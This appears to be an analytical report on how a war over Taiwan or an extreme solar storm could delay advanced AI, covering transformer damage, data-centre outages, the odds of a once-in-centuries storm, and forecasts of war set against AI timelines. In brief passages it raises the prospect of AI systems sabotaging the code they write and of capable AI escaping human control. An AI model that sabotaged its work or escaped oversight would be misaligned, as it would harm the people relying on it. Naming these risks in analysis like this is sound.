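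### Can AI systems replace the missing researchers?

AI systems already write most of the code at the leading AI companies, so losing programmers would do less damage than it would have a few years ago. A model remains available when the engineers who use it leave for military service, and a company can copy it to a safer site. The model also retains what it learned before the war, much as scientists after 1914 kept citing older enemy papers, but it would lack new discoveries the enemy kept secret.

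How much this would protect research depends on what the remaining people have to do themselves. Suppose AI does 80% of a company's research and the war takes half the staff. If people and AI systems can work separately, output falls by only 10%. If every experiment needs a person to approve it or interpret the results, output could fall by half. The TasteVal results described earlier suggest that AI can increasingly choose and interpret experiments, at least in small projects. But in wartime, officials worried about sabotage might want people to check more of the code AI writes.

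Power and chips would matter even more to such a company, because it would need them to run its AI researchers and to test their ideas. Iaria and colleagues cite work by Waldinger showing that skilled people contribute more to scientific output than equipment does. In AI research, automation could make equipment the larger contributor. A highly automated company could cope well with conscription or the loss of foreign staff but would almost stop working in a long blackout.

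### Cooperation on safety

War would probably stop much of the limited cooperation on AI safety. The United States and China signed the Bletchley Declaration of 2023, which promised cooperation on the risks of advanced AI. In 2024 their presidents agreed that people, not AI, should control decisions to use nuclear weapons. If the two countries were at war, neither could easily check whether the other was keeping these promises, and officials who proposed sharing safety research would risk being accused of helping the enemy.

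*Taiwan war timelines might be shorter than AI timelines* suggests that a war could lead to secret state AI projects with little room for safety research or coordination. This is openly speculative, but the OSRD's priorities make it plausible. If a new system could help win a battle, its developers would find it hard to justify months of extra testing. But commanders need systems that follow orders and resist hacking, so research on reliability and security might get more money. Research on whether much more capable AI might escape human control would be easier to postpone, because it would do little to win the current war.

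A delay caused by a chip shortage would still give safety researchers more time to study existing models before stronger ones arrived. But they would need staff, chips and access to the models, and the military would be competing for all of these. In Gan's scenario, safety research gets only 5% of the leading company's compute even in peacetime. Secrecy could also prevent outside researchers from examining the most capable models or warning other developers about flaws they found.

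If methods improved during the chip shortage, developers could apply several years of new ideas to much larger training runs once supplies recovered. Capabilities might then rise faster than they had before the war, and safety teams would have had little chance to test their techniques on models of that size.

A dangerous crisis can also lead rivals to cooperate. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union signed a treaty banning most nuclear tests in August 1963, ten months after the Cuban missile crisis. But that crisis ended without a war, and after the First World War scientific cooperation took years to recover. Organisers barred Germans from every international conference in 1919 and still barred them from about half in 1924 and 1925. In 1922, Allied scientists rejected a proposal from neutral countries to readmit their former enemies to the main international research council.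 The boycott officially ended only in June 1926, more than seven years after the fighting, and Germany's scientific academies declined the invitation to join. In the Taiwan example, chip production returned to its prewar rate within about three years. If trust took as long to return as it did after the First World War, AI companies would have a full supply of new chips several years before American and Chinese researchers resumed joint work on safety.

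## Solar storms

An extreme solar storm would threaten the power supply of AI data centres far more than the chips inside them. It would hit North America, where most AI chips run, harder than East Asia, where most of the chip factories are.

### From the Sun to the power grid

A solar storm usually begins with a flare, a burst of light and X-rays from the tangled magnetic fields around a group of sunspots. The light reaches Earth in eight minutes. The upper atmosphere absorbs the X-rays, which can disturb radio signals but cannot harm equipment on the ground. The indirect dangers can still be serious. In 1967, a solar storm jammed American early-warning radars, and US leaders blamed the Soviet Union (Sidder 2026, *The Economic Costs of Solar Storms*).

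The Sun may also throw out a burst of very fast protons, called a radiation storm, which reaches Earth within minutes or hours. The protons can damage satellites. The atmosphere stops nearly all of them, but the most energetic ones set off showers of other particles, including neutrons, and some of those reach the ground.

A coronal mass ejection (CME) is slower and more dangerous to power grids. It is a cloud of magnetised gas that can weigh ten billion tonnes. It usually takes between 14 hours and four days to reach Earth. The CME of September 1859 took 17.6 hours, averaging about 2,400 kilometres a second.

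The direction of the CME's magnetic field matters as much as its speed. The effect is much stronger if the field points south, opposite to Earth's, because the two fields then link up and a lot of energy flows into Earth's field. A CME in August 1972 reached Earth in a record 14.6 hours but did little harm to power grids because its field pointed north. Spacecraft can measure the direction only when the cloud reaches them, about 1.5 million kilometres from Earth. If the cloud is moving at 2,000 kilometres a second, grid operators may know a day ahead that a storm is coming, but they get only about 12 minutes' notice of how bad it will be.

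When the CME arrives, it causes a geomagnetic storm, driving electric currents of millions of amperes through the upper atmosphere and making Earth's magnetic field fluctuate. The changing magnetic field creates an electric field in the ground, which pushes current through any long conductor. Where the ground is rock that conducts poorly, such as granite, more of the current flows through power lines.

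### Why chips would survive and transformers might not

Like the slow part of a nuclear pulse, the storm's electric field is weak and becomes dangerous only along long conductors. *Major Space Weather Risks Identified via Coupled Physics-Engineering-Economic Modeling* (Oughton, Bor and colleagues, 2024) estimates that a storm expected once in 250 years would produce a peak field of about 32 volts per kilometre in the United States. That field would induce about a thousandth of a volt across a chip, but about 1,100 volts along some transmission lines. If such a line, its transformers and the ground had a total resistance of five ohms, 1,100 volts would drive a current of 220 amperes.

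The magnetic disturbance wouldn't erase stored data either. The 1859 storm weakened Earth's field near the equator by less than a millionth of a tesla, and a fridge magnet's field is thousands of times stronger than that.

Radiation can flip bits in a computer's memory, but airliners already carry computers at altitudes with a few hundred times as many neutrons as at sea level. In November 2025 the Sun produced the largest burst of radiation measured at ground level in almost 20 years. It increased the dose on one transatlantic flight by 43%, according to *Last Year's Monster Solar Storm Gave a Transatlantic Flight a 43% Radiation Boost* (Lee, 2026).

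Solar storms seem to damage some ordinary equipment through the power supply. *Assessing the impact of space weather on the electric power grid* (Schrijver, Dobbins and colleagues, 2014) examined 11,242 insurance claims for electrical equipment at North American businesses between 2000 and 2010. Claims were about 20% more frequent on the 5% of days with the most geomagnetic activity. The likely cause is fluctuations in the grid's voltage, which data centres filter out with batteries and power conditioners. The study suggests a small, steady number of failures, which is very different from a single storm destroying chips across a continent.

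Large transformers are much more exposed. They raise the voltage of electricity for long-distance transmission and lower it again at the other end. Each has an iron core carrying a magnetic field that normally alternates in direction at 50 or 60 cycles a second. The storm's current changes so slowly that it adds a nearly steady field in one direction, and the core can no longer hold the whole field during half of each cycle. The excess leaks into the surrounding metal and heats it. The transformer also distorts the current passing through it and draws much more reactive power, which grids need to keep their voltage up.

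Satellites have little atmosphere to shield them from charged particles, which can damage their electronics. Storms also make the upper atmosphere swell, which drags low satellites down. Two Canadian communications satellites failed during disturbed space weather in January 1994, and one took six months to recover. Storms also distort the signals of navigation satellites, which many industries use to keep time.

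Undersea internet cables carry data as light, which a storm does not affect, but they need amplifiers every 50 to 100 kilometres, powered through a copper conductor thousands of kilometres long. In the 1989 storm the voltage along a transatlantic cable shifted by about 700 volts, and the cable kept working. A stronger storm might disable some amplifiers, and ships would need weeks or months to replace them. The failures would cut off foreign users, but a company could keep training a model inside a single American data centre.

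### Past storms

Scientists often compare storms by the Dst index, which is the average drop, in nanoteslas (nT), in the magnetic field at four observatories near the equator. The normal field there is about 30,000 nT.

| Storm | Lowest Dst | Main damage |
|---|---|---|
| September 1859 | About −850 nT (estimated) | Telegraph failures on several continents, some fires |
| March 1989 | −589 nT | Nine-hour blackout for six million people in Quebec, damaged transformers |
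| October 2003 | −383 nT | Blackout of under an hour for 50,000 customers in Sweden, failed transformers in South Africa |
| May 2024 | About −410 nT | Errors in satellite navigation, no major blackout |

The 1859 storm is named after Richard Carrington, a British astronomer who saw the flare. People saw the aurora almost as far south as Panama, and telegraph wires threw sparks and gave operators electric shocks. Researchers reconstructed its Dst from sparse measurements, so the figure is rough. A comparable CME crossed Earth's orbit in July 2012 but missed the planet. Two teams calculated that a direct hit would have produced a Dst between −480 and about −1,180 nT, depending mainly on the direction of the magnetic field.

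In 1989 a solar storm distorted currents in Quebec's grid, causing safety equipment to disconnect devices that supported the grid's voltage. The grid collapsed in about 90 seconds. Two transformers failed in the collapse because hydroelectric dams kept sending them power that they could not pass on. The storm also ruined transformer equipment at the Salem nuclear plant in New Jersey. *Solar storm Risk to the north American electric grid* (2013), a report from the insurance market Lloyd's, puts the economic cost of the Quebec blackout at C$13.2 billion. Oughton and colleagues put the total cost of repairs at $13.2 million. The two figures cover different things, but the matching digits suggest that someone changed millions to billions by mistake.

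The storm of May 2024 was the strongest in two decades. Oughton and colleagues estimate that the electric field peaked at about 12 volts per kilometre in isolated places in the United States. Farmers had trouble with satellite-guided tractors, but the grid kept working.

Another large storm struck on 10 October 2026. The solar wind reached 904 kilometres a second and the southward part of its magnetic field reached 29 nT, according to *Severe Geomagnetic Storm Hits Earth as Solar Wind Peaks at 904 km/s* (2026). In its weekly summary, the US weather agency NOAA (2026) rated the storm G3, the third of five levels. The Sun is now past the peak of its 11-year cycle, but some of the biggest storms on record came during the declining phase of a cycle.

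### How badly could a storm damage the grid?

John Kappenman, an engineer at the American consultancy Metatech, presented the most alarming forecast at a 2008 workshop of the US National Research Council. He thought a long blackout could cost $1 trillion to $2 trillion in the first year and that full recovery could take 4 to 10 years, according to *The Economic Impact of Critical National Infrastructure Failure Due to Space Weather* (2021). In his worst case, a storm would wreck more than 300 of the largest transformers and leave 130 million people without power for several years. JASON, a group of scientists that advises the US government, reviewed this scenario in 2011 and did not find it convincing. According to Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation, the Department of Homeland Security noted that Kappenman was the only source of such extreme estimates.

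A 2014 study by Schulte in den Bäumen and colleagues estimated that a severe storm would cost the world $2.4 trillion to $3.4 trillion. *Socio-economic hazards and impacts of space weather* (2015) treats this as essentially confirming the workshop's figures. But the 2014 study assumed that the affected region would lose 10% of its generating capacity for up to a year, and it gave no evidence that a storm would cause such an outage.

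Lloyd's expected a repeat of the 1859 storm to leave 20 to 40 million Americans without power for 16 days to two years, depending mostly on how many spare transformers were available. The area between Washington and New York was most at risk. Even 10 to 20 failed transformers could cause a long blackout there if they all served the same cities. Lloyd's modeled transformer heating but not the kind of voltage collapse that blacked out Quebec.

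The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), which sets reliability standards for the grid, considers voltage collapse the most likely outcome. In its *2012 Special Reliability Assessment Interim Report*, NERC expected operators to restore power within hours or days, and its analysis did not support forecasts that many transformers would fail. Some old or poorly designed transformers might fail, but losing a few would rarely endanger the wider system. NERC works closely with the power companies, which would have to pay for better protection, so it has some reason to play down the danger.

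David Roodman, then a researcher at Open Philanthropy, tested both views in *The risk of geomagnetic storms to the grid* (Roodman, 2015). He traced Kappenman's scenario to the claim that a once-a-century storm could be ten times as intense as the one in 1989. Kappenman got this ratio by comparing two rates of change in the magnetic field, his estimated peak of 4,800 nT per minute for a storm in May 1921 and the 479 nT per minute he gave for the disturbance that blacked out Quebec in 1989.

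The 1921 figure came from Sweden, where the storm melted some telegraph wires. The engineer David Stenquist knew how much current each kind of wire could carry. The field must have exceeded 6.3 volts per kilometre because copper wires melted, but stayed below 20 because iron wires survived. Stenquist estimated it at 10. Later authors cited one another instead of Stenquist, and eventually reported the upper limit of 20 as a measurement. With the correct value of 10, Kappenman's method gives about 2,500 nT per minute.

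Roodman also objects that the ratio compares the worst spot in one storm with a wide region in another. The highest reading in 1989 was 1,994 nT per minute, in Denmark, and a Swedish observatory recorded 2,688 in a storm in 1982. The 1921 storm may therefore have been no stronger than those of the 1980s. Roodman concludes that the worst storm we can infer from history is about twice as strong as anything modern grids have faced. He doubts that a storm twice as strong would destroy hundreds of transformers instead of a handful, although he can't rule out a threshold beyond which damage rises steeply.

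Roodman (2015) explains in *Coming Down to Earth* that the evidence from transformers is mixed. Japanese engineers passed 200 amperes of steady current through a scale model of a vulnerable design. The model heated up by 110°C over 20 to 30 minutes and then stabilised, and the engineers judged that the effect on its lifetime was small. Tests in Finland and Quebec were also reassuring, but the Finnish and Japanese engineers tested new equipment that was not carrying its usual load.

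Real transformers have sometimes failed slowly. After the 2003 storm, gas from overheated insulation began building up in the cooling oil of eight South African transformers (twelve, according to Lloyd's), and they broke down over the following weeks and months. Engineers had thought South Africa's grid was safe because the country is far from the poles. The currents there may have been too weak to trigger the safety switches but strong enough to start lasting damage. Engineers at ABB, which at the time owned the firms that had made most of America's large transformers, blamed a poor design. But they did not publish enough of their model for outsiders to check it.

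Oughton and colleagues modeled more than 10,000 American substations and simulated how often their transformers would fail. In their model, a once-in-100-years storm would cut power to about 4.1 million people and a once-in-250-years storm to about 5.7 million, less than 2% of the population. In a version published in September 2026, the figure is 5.1 million, with outages lasting from hours to weeks, according to Slashdot's *Where a Massive Solar Storm Could Take Down the US Power Grid* (2026).

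These figures leave out voltage collapse, so the number of people who lose power for a few hours or days could be far higher. But the model also applies the worst field at every location at once, which exaggerates the storm. When Oughton and colleagues compared its output with currents measured in May 2024, the correlation ranged from 0.02 to 0.70 across sites. The model is more useful for showing which regions are vulnerable than for predicting how many transformers would fail.

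Rivers, Gajewski and Denkenberger (2024), in *Global transformer overheating from geomagnetic storms*, considered a far rarer storm, expected once in 10,000 years. They estimated that about 1% of people in Europe and North America would lose power for months or years. They extrapolated from only 37 years of magnetic data, and reviewers warned that the results for particular regions could be wrong by orders of magnitude.

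NERC's forecast fits the record best. A storm like that of 1859 would probably black out large areas for hours or days, and some places that lost several transformers might wait weeks or months for power. For half the United States to lose power for several years, far more transformers would have to fail than in any past storm. But modern grids have existed for only a few decades, and nobody has tested old, heavily loaded transformers in large numbers.

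### Replacing transformers

Manufacturers build the largest transformers to order, and each can weigh hundreds of tonnes. In 2011 American utilities waited 5 to 12 months for a domestic transformer and 6 to 16 months for an imported one. Demand has since grown much faster than production, partly because of new data centres. In mid-2025 the consultancy Wood Mackenzie put the average wait at 128 weeks for large power transformers and 144 weeks for those that connect power stations to the grid.

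Utilities spend most of that time waiting for a factory to start work. After a storm, governments could move utilities to the front of the queue or let them take finished transformers from other customers. Many utilities also keep spares. Large transformers often come in sets of three, and utilities usually buy a fourth.

Kappenman estimated that a once-a-century storm would put 368 to 1,003 American transformers at risk, and that one factory could make 30 to 50 a year. If ten factories each made 40 a year for the United States alone, they could replace that many in one to two and a half years. A shortage that long would be a national emergency, but it is well under the 4 to 10 years in the 2008 forecast.

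A solar storm that destroyed a few hundred large transformers could delay construction of AI data centres, even in places that never lost power. New data centres need large transformers from the same factories that would make the replacements, so their developers would be among the customers waiting.

### What an outage would do to AI

Geography protects most chip production from geomagnetic storms, which are strongest near the magnetic poles. The northern magnetic pole is on the American side of the Arctic. Washington is about 48 degrees north of the magnetic equator, Beijing 31 and TSMC's home city of Hsinchu only 16. Roodman's review of European observatories found that the strongest disturbances mostly stay above 55 degrees. Northern Virginia, which has the world's largest cluster of data centres, is in the corridor that Lloyd's considered most at risk. Texas is safer, because it is further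 south and its grid is mostly separate from those of other states.

A one-day blackout would do little harm. Data centres usually have batteries and a day or two of diesel for their generators. Some sites built for training models have less backup, but developers regularly save copies of a model during training and can resume from the last one. A fab that lost power might have to scrap the wafers in its machines, as in the earthquakes and power cuts described earlier. TSMC's most exposed leading-edge fab is in Arizona. If it made 5% of the world's AI chips and lost three months of output, the loss would delay growth in world compute by less than a week.

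Losing satellite timing would cause less trouble than losing power. Data centres use satellite signals to set their clocks, but many also have atomic clocks or precise oscillators that stay accurate for hours or days. Servers training a model mainly need their clocks to match one another, which doesn't require a satellite. Grid operators also use satellite timing to coordinate distant equipment, so losing it could make it harder to restore power after a blackout. In 2003 a solar storm caused a 30-hour outage of an American system that makes satellite navigation accurate enough for aircraft.

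Backup fuel could not keep a large AI site running for a month. A one-gigawatt data centre would burn about six million litres of diesel a day, or 200 tanker loads. Hospitals and water companies would need the same fuel, and refineries and petrol stations need electricity to supply it. Sites with their own gas turbines could last longer if the pipelines kept working.

The chips would be idle but undamaged, and factories in Asia would still be making more. Suppose the blackout covered a fifth of American AI compute for a month. The United States has about 72% of the world total, so about 14% of global compute would stop, equivalent to losing about four days of the world's computing. If every American data centre lost power for a month, the country's developers would fall a month behind. They could make up some of this later, because with their stock of chips growing 2.5-fold a year, the lost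 computing would take 12 days a year later.

A year-long blackout would be much worse, but companies would have time to adapt. They could send new chips to places with power and move some of the old ones by truck. If a fifth of American compute had no power all year and all new chips went elsewhere, world compute would be about two months behind at first and just over three weeks behind by the end of the year.

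If all American data centres had no power for a year, chipmakers would lose most of their customers. If they cut output to 28% of its earlier rate, matching the share of world compute outside the United States, the compute stock would be nine months behind when power returned. American research would have lost a year.

| Length of blackout | A fifth of American AI compute without power | All American AI compute without power |
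|---|---|---|
| One day | A few hours | About a day, plus time to restart |
| One month | About four days | 12 days to a month |
| One year | Three weeks to two months | Nine months to a year |

The last column describes outages far larger than NERC or Oughton and colleagues expect. Even Kappenman's worst case would leave more than half of Americans with power. The table also assumes that the economy recovers when power returns. A year without power in the country's richest region could cause a financial crash, which might leave AI companies unable to pay for chips long after the outage ended.

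Developers elsewhere would keep working. China's grid is less exposed because of its magnetic latitude. If the United States lost a year, Chinese developers, who are only a few months behind, could well reach the next milestones first, and the world as a whole would be delayed less than American companies. But Chinese developers have far fewer chips and would progress more slowly than the Americans would have.

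### How often such storms come

The best-known estimate comes from Pete Riley, a space scientist, who in 2012 put the chance of another storm like the one in 1859 at 12% per decade. He assumed that storms follow a power law, in which each doubling of strength makes them rarer by the same factor. About 65 storms a decade exceed 100 nT on the Dst index. If each doubling made storms 7.5 times rarer, the chance of one reaching 850 nT would be about 12% per decade.

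Roodman found that the strongest storms are rarer than a power law predicts. An exponential curve, in which storms become rarer by the same factor with each additional 100 nT of strength, fits the record better. If that factor were 3.4, the chance of a storm reaching 850 nT would be 0.7% per decade. The two curves nearly match for ordinary storms, and there have been too few extreme ones to settle which curve is right.

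Roodman's first estimate, in 2015, was 0.33% per decade, with a 95% confidence interval of 0% to 4%. He then tested his statistical methods on millions of artificial data sets and found that most of the methods gave intervals that were too narrow when large events were scarce. *Updating My Risk Estimate for the Geomagnetic “Big One”* (Roodman, 2017) raised the estimate to 0.70% and widened the interval to 0% to 11.6%. His new upper limit is almost the same as Riley's estimate. The Dst record he used starts in 1957, so it leaves out the 1859 storm.

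Other estimates fall in between. Ryuho Kataoka applied Riley's method to Japanese measurements going back to 1924 and got 4% to 6%. In 2017 Riley and Jeffrey Love got 10% with a power law but 3% with a curve that falls faster. In 2019 David Moriña and colleagues estimated 0.5% to 1.9%.

Lloyd's used old reports of auroras instead. Between 817 and 1570, writers in the Middle East and North Africa recorded five auroras that each suggest a storm as strong as that of 1859, an average of one every 151 years. Records from East Asia suggest one about every 250 years. Such reports can be mistaken, and many auroras must have gone unrecorded. *Space Weather*, part of a US government risk assessment, also gives an average interval of about 150 years, but with a range of 70 to 600 years.

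| Estimate | Chance per decade of a storm like that of 1859 |
|---|---|
| Riley (2012) | 12% |
| Kataoka (2013) | 4–6% |
| Lloyd's (2013) | About 6% |
| Roodman (2015) | 0.33% |
| Roodman (2017) | 0.70% |
| Riley and Love (2017) | 3% or 10%, depending on the curve |
| Moriña and colleagues (2019) | 0.5–1.9% |

Given these figures, a few per cent per decade is a reasonable estimate of the chance of the storm. The chance of a blackout lasting months is lower, because most of the evidence suggests that the grid would recover sooner.

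Earth's response to the strongest solar storms may be stronger than expected, according to YubaNet's *Extreme solar storms can hit Earth harder than thought* (2026). Many scientists had thought that the response levels off when the solar wind becomes very intense, but researchers at the University of Alaska Fairbanks found that this plateau could be an illusion caused by uncertain solar wind measurements. The finding hardly affects Roodman's estimate, which uses ground measurements, but it matters for calculations that start from the solar wind, such as those of what the 2012 CME would have done.

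### Much larger events

Tree rings contain traces of a radiation storm that was probably many times stronger than any that instruments have recorded. In 2012 Fusa Miyake and colleagues reported that radiocarbon in Japanese cedars had jumped by about 1.2% between AD 774 and 775. High-energy particles make radiocarbon when they strike the atmosphere. Evidence from ice cores later strengthened the case that these particles came from the Sun.

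Tree rings record solar particles but not magnetic storms, so they provide very little evidence about how strong past magnetic storms were. Intense radiation doesn't always come with a severe magnetic storm. The CME of 1972, for example, brought an intense radiation storm but little trouble for power grids. The event of 774 might have come with an enormous geomagnetic storm or a fairly ordinary one.

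A repeat could disable many satellites, but it would probably interrupt computers on the ground rather than destroy them. When Meta trained its largest Llama 3 model on 16,384 H100 chips in 2024, errors in the processors' on-chip memory stopped the work 19 times in 54 days. If cosmic radiation caused all 19 and a storm made it a thousand times stronger, training would stop every four minutes. The company would have to pause until the radiation died down, probably within a day or so. Neutrons can also burn out high-voltage transistors in power supplies, and technicians would have to replace those.

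The Sun might be capable of larger flares. Vasilyev and colleagues (2024) examined 56,450 Sun-like stars that the Kepler space telescope observed and found 2,889 superflares on 2,527 of them. They estimated that such a star produces a flare of more than 10²⁷ joules about once a century. The 1859 flare probably released about a twentieth of that much energy.

The light from a 10²⁷-joule flare would not harm electronics on the ground. The Sun emits that much energy every 2.6 seconds, so a flare lasting a quarter of an hour would make it about 0.3% brighter, and the atmosphere would absorb the X-rays. The danger would come from protons or a coronal mass ejection (CME). Kepler measured only light, so its data do not show whether either accompanied the flares it recorded. Strong magnetic fields on some stars may keep the gas from escaping even during a very large flare, and a CME that did escape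 would usually miss Earth.

The Sun may also be calmer than the stars in the sample. Faster rotation makes a star more active, and astronomers do not know how fast many of those stars rotate. At one superflare a century, the Sun would have produced about a hundred in the past 10,000 years. Tree rings and ice cores from that period show only a handful of radiation storms like the one in 774. Either the Sun flares less often than those stars, or most of its superflares do not send a comparable burst of particles to Earth.

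## How likely a delay is

A shock can delay advanced AI only if it strikes before the AI is developed and does lasting damage to research or the supply of compute. A delay is therefore less likely the sooner advanced AI would otherwise arrive, because there is less time for such a shock to occur.

### The fullest published estimate

Allyn-Feuer and Sanders give the most detailed estimate in their 2023 essay on whether transformative artificial general intelligence (AGI) will arrive by 2043. "Transformative" here means able to do nearly all valuable work, including physical work, at human cost or less. They list ten conditions for its arrival, estimate the chance of each given the ones before it, and multiply these to get a 0.4% chance of transformative AGI by 2043.

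Three of the essay's conditions concern shocks. It gives a 70% chance that war does not derail progress, 90% for pandemics and 95% for economic depressions. Multiplying these gives a 60% chance of avoiding all three, which leaves a 40% chance that at least one pushes transformative AGI past the deadline.

The war figure starts from forecasts about Taiwan. In July 2021, six superforecasters, people with outstanding records in forecasting tournaments, gave a median probability of 14% that a conflict between China and Taiwan would kill at least 100 people within five years. If the risk stays constant, the chance of such a conflict within 15 years is 1 − 0.86³, or 36%. The essay also uses polls in which 6%, 11% and 7% of international relations scholars predicted that China would use force against Taiwan within a year. It treats the average, 8%, as a yearly probability, which compounds to 71%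 over 15 years. Forecasts on the website Metaculus for a war between great powers or a world war by mid-century ranged from about 20% to 45%.

Allyn-Feuer and Sanders leaned towards lower numbers, about 30% for a war over Taiwan and 10% for a global war, because they had lived through a fairly peaceful period. They raised the total to 40% because they expect progress towards AGI to make war more likely. They put a 75% chance on such a war delaying transformative AGI beyond 2042, which gives a 30% risk of derailment (0.4 × 0.75).

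Some of these inputs are weak. If 8% of scholars expect an attack, the other 92% might each put the chance at 1% or at 40%, so the share who answer yes is a poor guide to the probability. A conflict that kills 100 people could also be a naval clash that leaves every fab running. The adjustment for AI is modest, though, because independent risks of 30% and 10% already combine to 37%.

The 40% chance of derailment excludes delays that still let AGI arrive before the deadline. A war in 2030 that delayed AI by three years would not count if AGI would otherwise have arrived in 2035. With the deadline moved to 2100, the essay's estimated chances of avoiding each kind of derailment rise to 90%, 95% and 98%, for a combined risk of 16%. The longer period allows more wars and pandemics, but it also leaves time to recover from them.

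Removing all three shocks would raise the essay's estimate only from 0.4% to about 0.7%. The estimate is low mostly because of the odds it assumes for technical conditions, such as a 16% chance that computation becomes cheap enough and a 40% chance that AI can learn new tasks quickly enough.

### Objections, and what has changed since 2023

Critics object that multiplying ten factors treats each one as a separate requirement, even though better software, for example, could make up for slower chips. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders reply that each probability is conditional on success at the earlier steps, and that anyone who thinks two steps would succeed or fail together can set one of them to 100%. This dispute matters little for the three shocks. Their combined risk would be 30% if pandemics and depressions derailed AGI only in cases where war did too, and 45% if no two of the three occurred in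 the same case.

The order of the conditions matters more. The essay first gives a 46% chance that the world will greatly expand its production of chips and power, and only then estimates the risk from war. But a world that has expanded chip production that much has probably not lost TSMC's fabs, so the remaining risk from war should be lower. If the 46% already allows for some wars, the essay counts them twice. The essay acknowledges in a footnote that another order might make more sense in places, but says the order matters less for 2043 than for 2100.

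Readers may also accept the method but find the estimated risk of derailment by war too high. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders answer that they struggle to be more than 80% confident of avoiding it, because so many conflicts could spread. Raising the estimated chance of avoiding it from 70% to 80% would reduce the combined risk of derailment from 40% to 32%.

AI progress has made several of the essay's premises out of date, most importantly its timing. The essay assumes that if transformative AGI came by 2043, it would come near the end of that period, leaving almost two decades in which a war or pandemic could delay it. It advises readers who expect AGI within five or ten years to lower its risk estimates substantially. It also treats a large research speedup from early AI as unlikely, which is harder to defend after the TasteVal results described earlier.

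The essay's central estimate of computing needs also looks too high. It assumes that a human brain performs 10²⁰ to 10²¹ operations a second. An H100 chip performs about 10¹⁵, so matching one person would take 100,000 to a million of them. The essay's range extends to needs 10,000 times smaller. Today's models run on far fewer chips, which suggests that the true figure is near that low end, at least for work done on a computer. The essay's account of chip supply has held up better. It predicted that AI companies cut off from Taiwan would find no free capacity at other fabs, and spare capacity is even scarcer now.

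### Which comes first

Statisticians treat a question like this as one of competing hazards. Suppose a shock has a constant hazard rate h, and advanced AI arrives at a constant hazard rate a. The chance that neither has happened by time t is e^(−(h+a)t). Multiplying this by h and adding up over all future times gives the chance that the shock comes first:

∫₀^∞ h × e^(−(h+a)t) dt = h / (h + a)

If the median wait for advanced AI is M years, then a is ln 2 / M, or about 0.69 / M. That makes a about 3.5% per year for a median wait of 20 years and about 14% per year for a median wait of five.

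| Yearly hazard of the shock | Median wait of 20 years | 10 years | 5 years | 2 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 22% | 13% | 7% | 3% |
| 3% | 46% | 30% | 18% | 8% |
| 5% | 59% | 42% | 27% | 13% |

The expected delay is this chance times the chance that the shock causes a delay, times the length of the delay. In the earlier example of a war that destroyed Taiwan's fabs, AI ended up 13 months behind if methods kept improving, and compute 2.4 years behind. Assume that such a war has a hazard of 3% a year and, if it comes before advanced AI, a 70% chance of causing a delay in that range. If the median wait for advanced AI is five years, the chance of a delay is about 12% and the expected delay is two to four months. If the median wait is 20 years, the chance is 32% and the expected delay is four to nine months. These expected delays are averages over possible futures, most with no delay from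 such a war and the rest with a delay of a year or more.

Constant rates are a simplification that allows advanced AI to arrive next month or in 40 years, and the long waits leave more time for a shock to come first. If advanced AI were certain to arrive in exactly five years, a shock with a 3% annual hazard would have a 14% chance of coming first, rather than 18%. If the chips installed by the end of the fourth year were already enough, losing chip production in the fifth would cause no delay, and the chance of a shock that causes a delay would fall to 11%.

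### How soon advanced AI might arrive

Forecasts of advanced AI depend heavily on how the question is worded. Grace and colleagues (2024) surveyed 2,778 researchers in late 2023 for *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*. The combined answers gave a 50% chance that machines could do every task better and more cheaply than human workers by 2047. When the question was instead when machines could fully automate every occupation, the 50% date was 2116. The date for tasks was also 13 years earlier than in a similar survey the year before. Answers that shift this much with wording and a year's news are a poor basis for precise calculations.

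Newer forecasts from people who study AI timelines closely are much earlier. *Taiwan war timelines might be shorter than AI timelines* notes that some of the forecasters behind AI 2027, a scenario in which progress takes off in that year, have since moved their median dates for superintelligence into the 2030s. Their models still give a substantial chance that it arrives before 2030. But these models depend on assumptions that nobody can yet check, such as how much AI will speed up AI research.

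A 50% chance by 2047 implies a median wait of about 20 years, which is hard to reconcile with METR's finding that AI time horizons have been growing roughly tenfold a year. A median wait of five to ten years fits recent progress better, and two years is possible. Transformative AGI, as Allyn-Feuer and Sanders define it, could take longer than AI that only matches experts at intellectual work, because robots and the cost of running AI at scale could hold it back.

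Many timeline models leave out shocks. According to *Taiwan war timelines might be shorter than AI timelines*, the all-things-considered forecasts of the AI Futures Project, the group behind AI 2027, do not mention a possible conflict over Taiwan. In another scenario, China does not blockade the island until 2034, and then only in response to American cyberattacks on Chinese AI development. The post accepts that a model may leave out such events but argues that forecasters should state the omission and estimate how likely the events are.

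If a forecasting model assumes uninterrupted chip supplies, the expected delay from shocks should be added to its date. A survey respondent who answers 2047 may already have allowed for wars and recessions, so adding a delay to that answer could count them twice.

### A war over Taiwan

American intelligence agencies judged in their annual threat assessment of March 2026 that China's leaders did not plan to invade Taiwan in 2027 and had no fixed timetable for unification, Army Times (2026) reports. They added that Chinese officials recognise that an amphibious invasion would "carry a high risk of failure", according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Intelligence* (2026). The 2027 date comes from Xi Jinping's reported order that his armed forces be ready by then, not from a plan to attack.

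By October, US officials thought an invasion of Taiwan before 2028 was increasingly unlikely, according to The Straits Times' *US sees Chinese invasion of Taiwan unlikely in 2027 despite 2027 timeline* (2026). Purges had reduced the commission that runs China's armed forces from seven members to two active ones, including Xi. Beijing also wanted to see whether Taiwan's 2028 election would produce a friendlier government.

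The same officials expected more danger from 2028 if the Democratic Progressive Party (DPP), which champions Taiwan's separate identity, won a fourth term in a row. A fourth term now looks more likely because the DPP won 10 of the 22 top posts in local elections on 28 November 2026, up from five in 2022 (Ha, 2026, *China & Taiwan Update, December 1, 2026*), though it failed to win Taipei. Liu (2026) argues in *The Taiwan Strait is not on the verge of war* that many observers overstate the danger and that the talk of 2027 causes needless panic. The intelligence supports Liu about 2027 but is less reassuring about later years.

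The officials are fairly reliable about the next year or so, because they can see secret reports that other forecasters cannot and because preparations for an invasion would be hard to hide. They are less reliable about 2029 or 2030, because Xi may not have decided what to do then and because the October account comes from four unnamed people.

Public forecasts give probabilities for a conflict over Taiwan. In mid-December 2025, the RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Forecasted Questions* gave a consensus probability of 1% that China would invade, blockade or attack Taiwan's main island in the six months from 25 November. In November 2025, Metaculus forecasters gave a 10% chance of a full-scale invasion by 2028 (casens, 2022, *Will China launch a full-scale invasion of Taiwan by the following years?*). Forecasts on a related question gave a 40% chance of a full-scale blockade before 2030 and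 a 70% chance before 2035.

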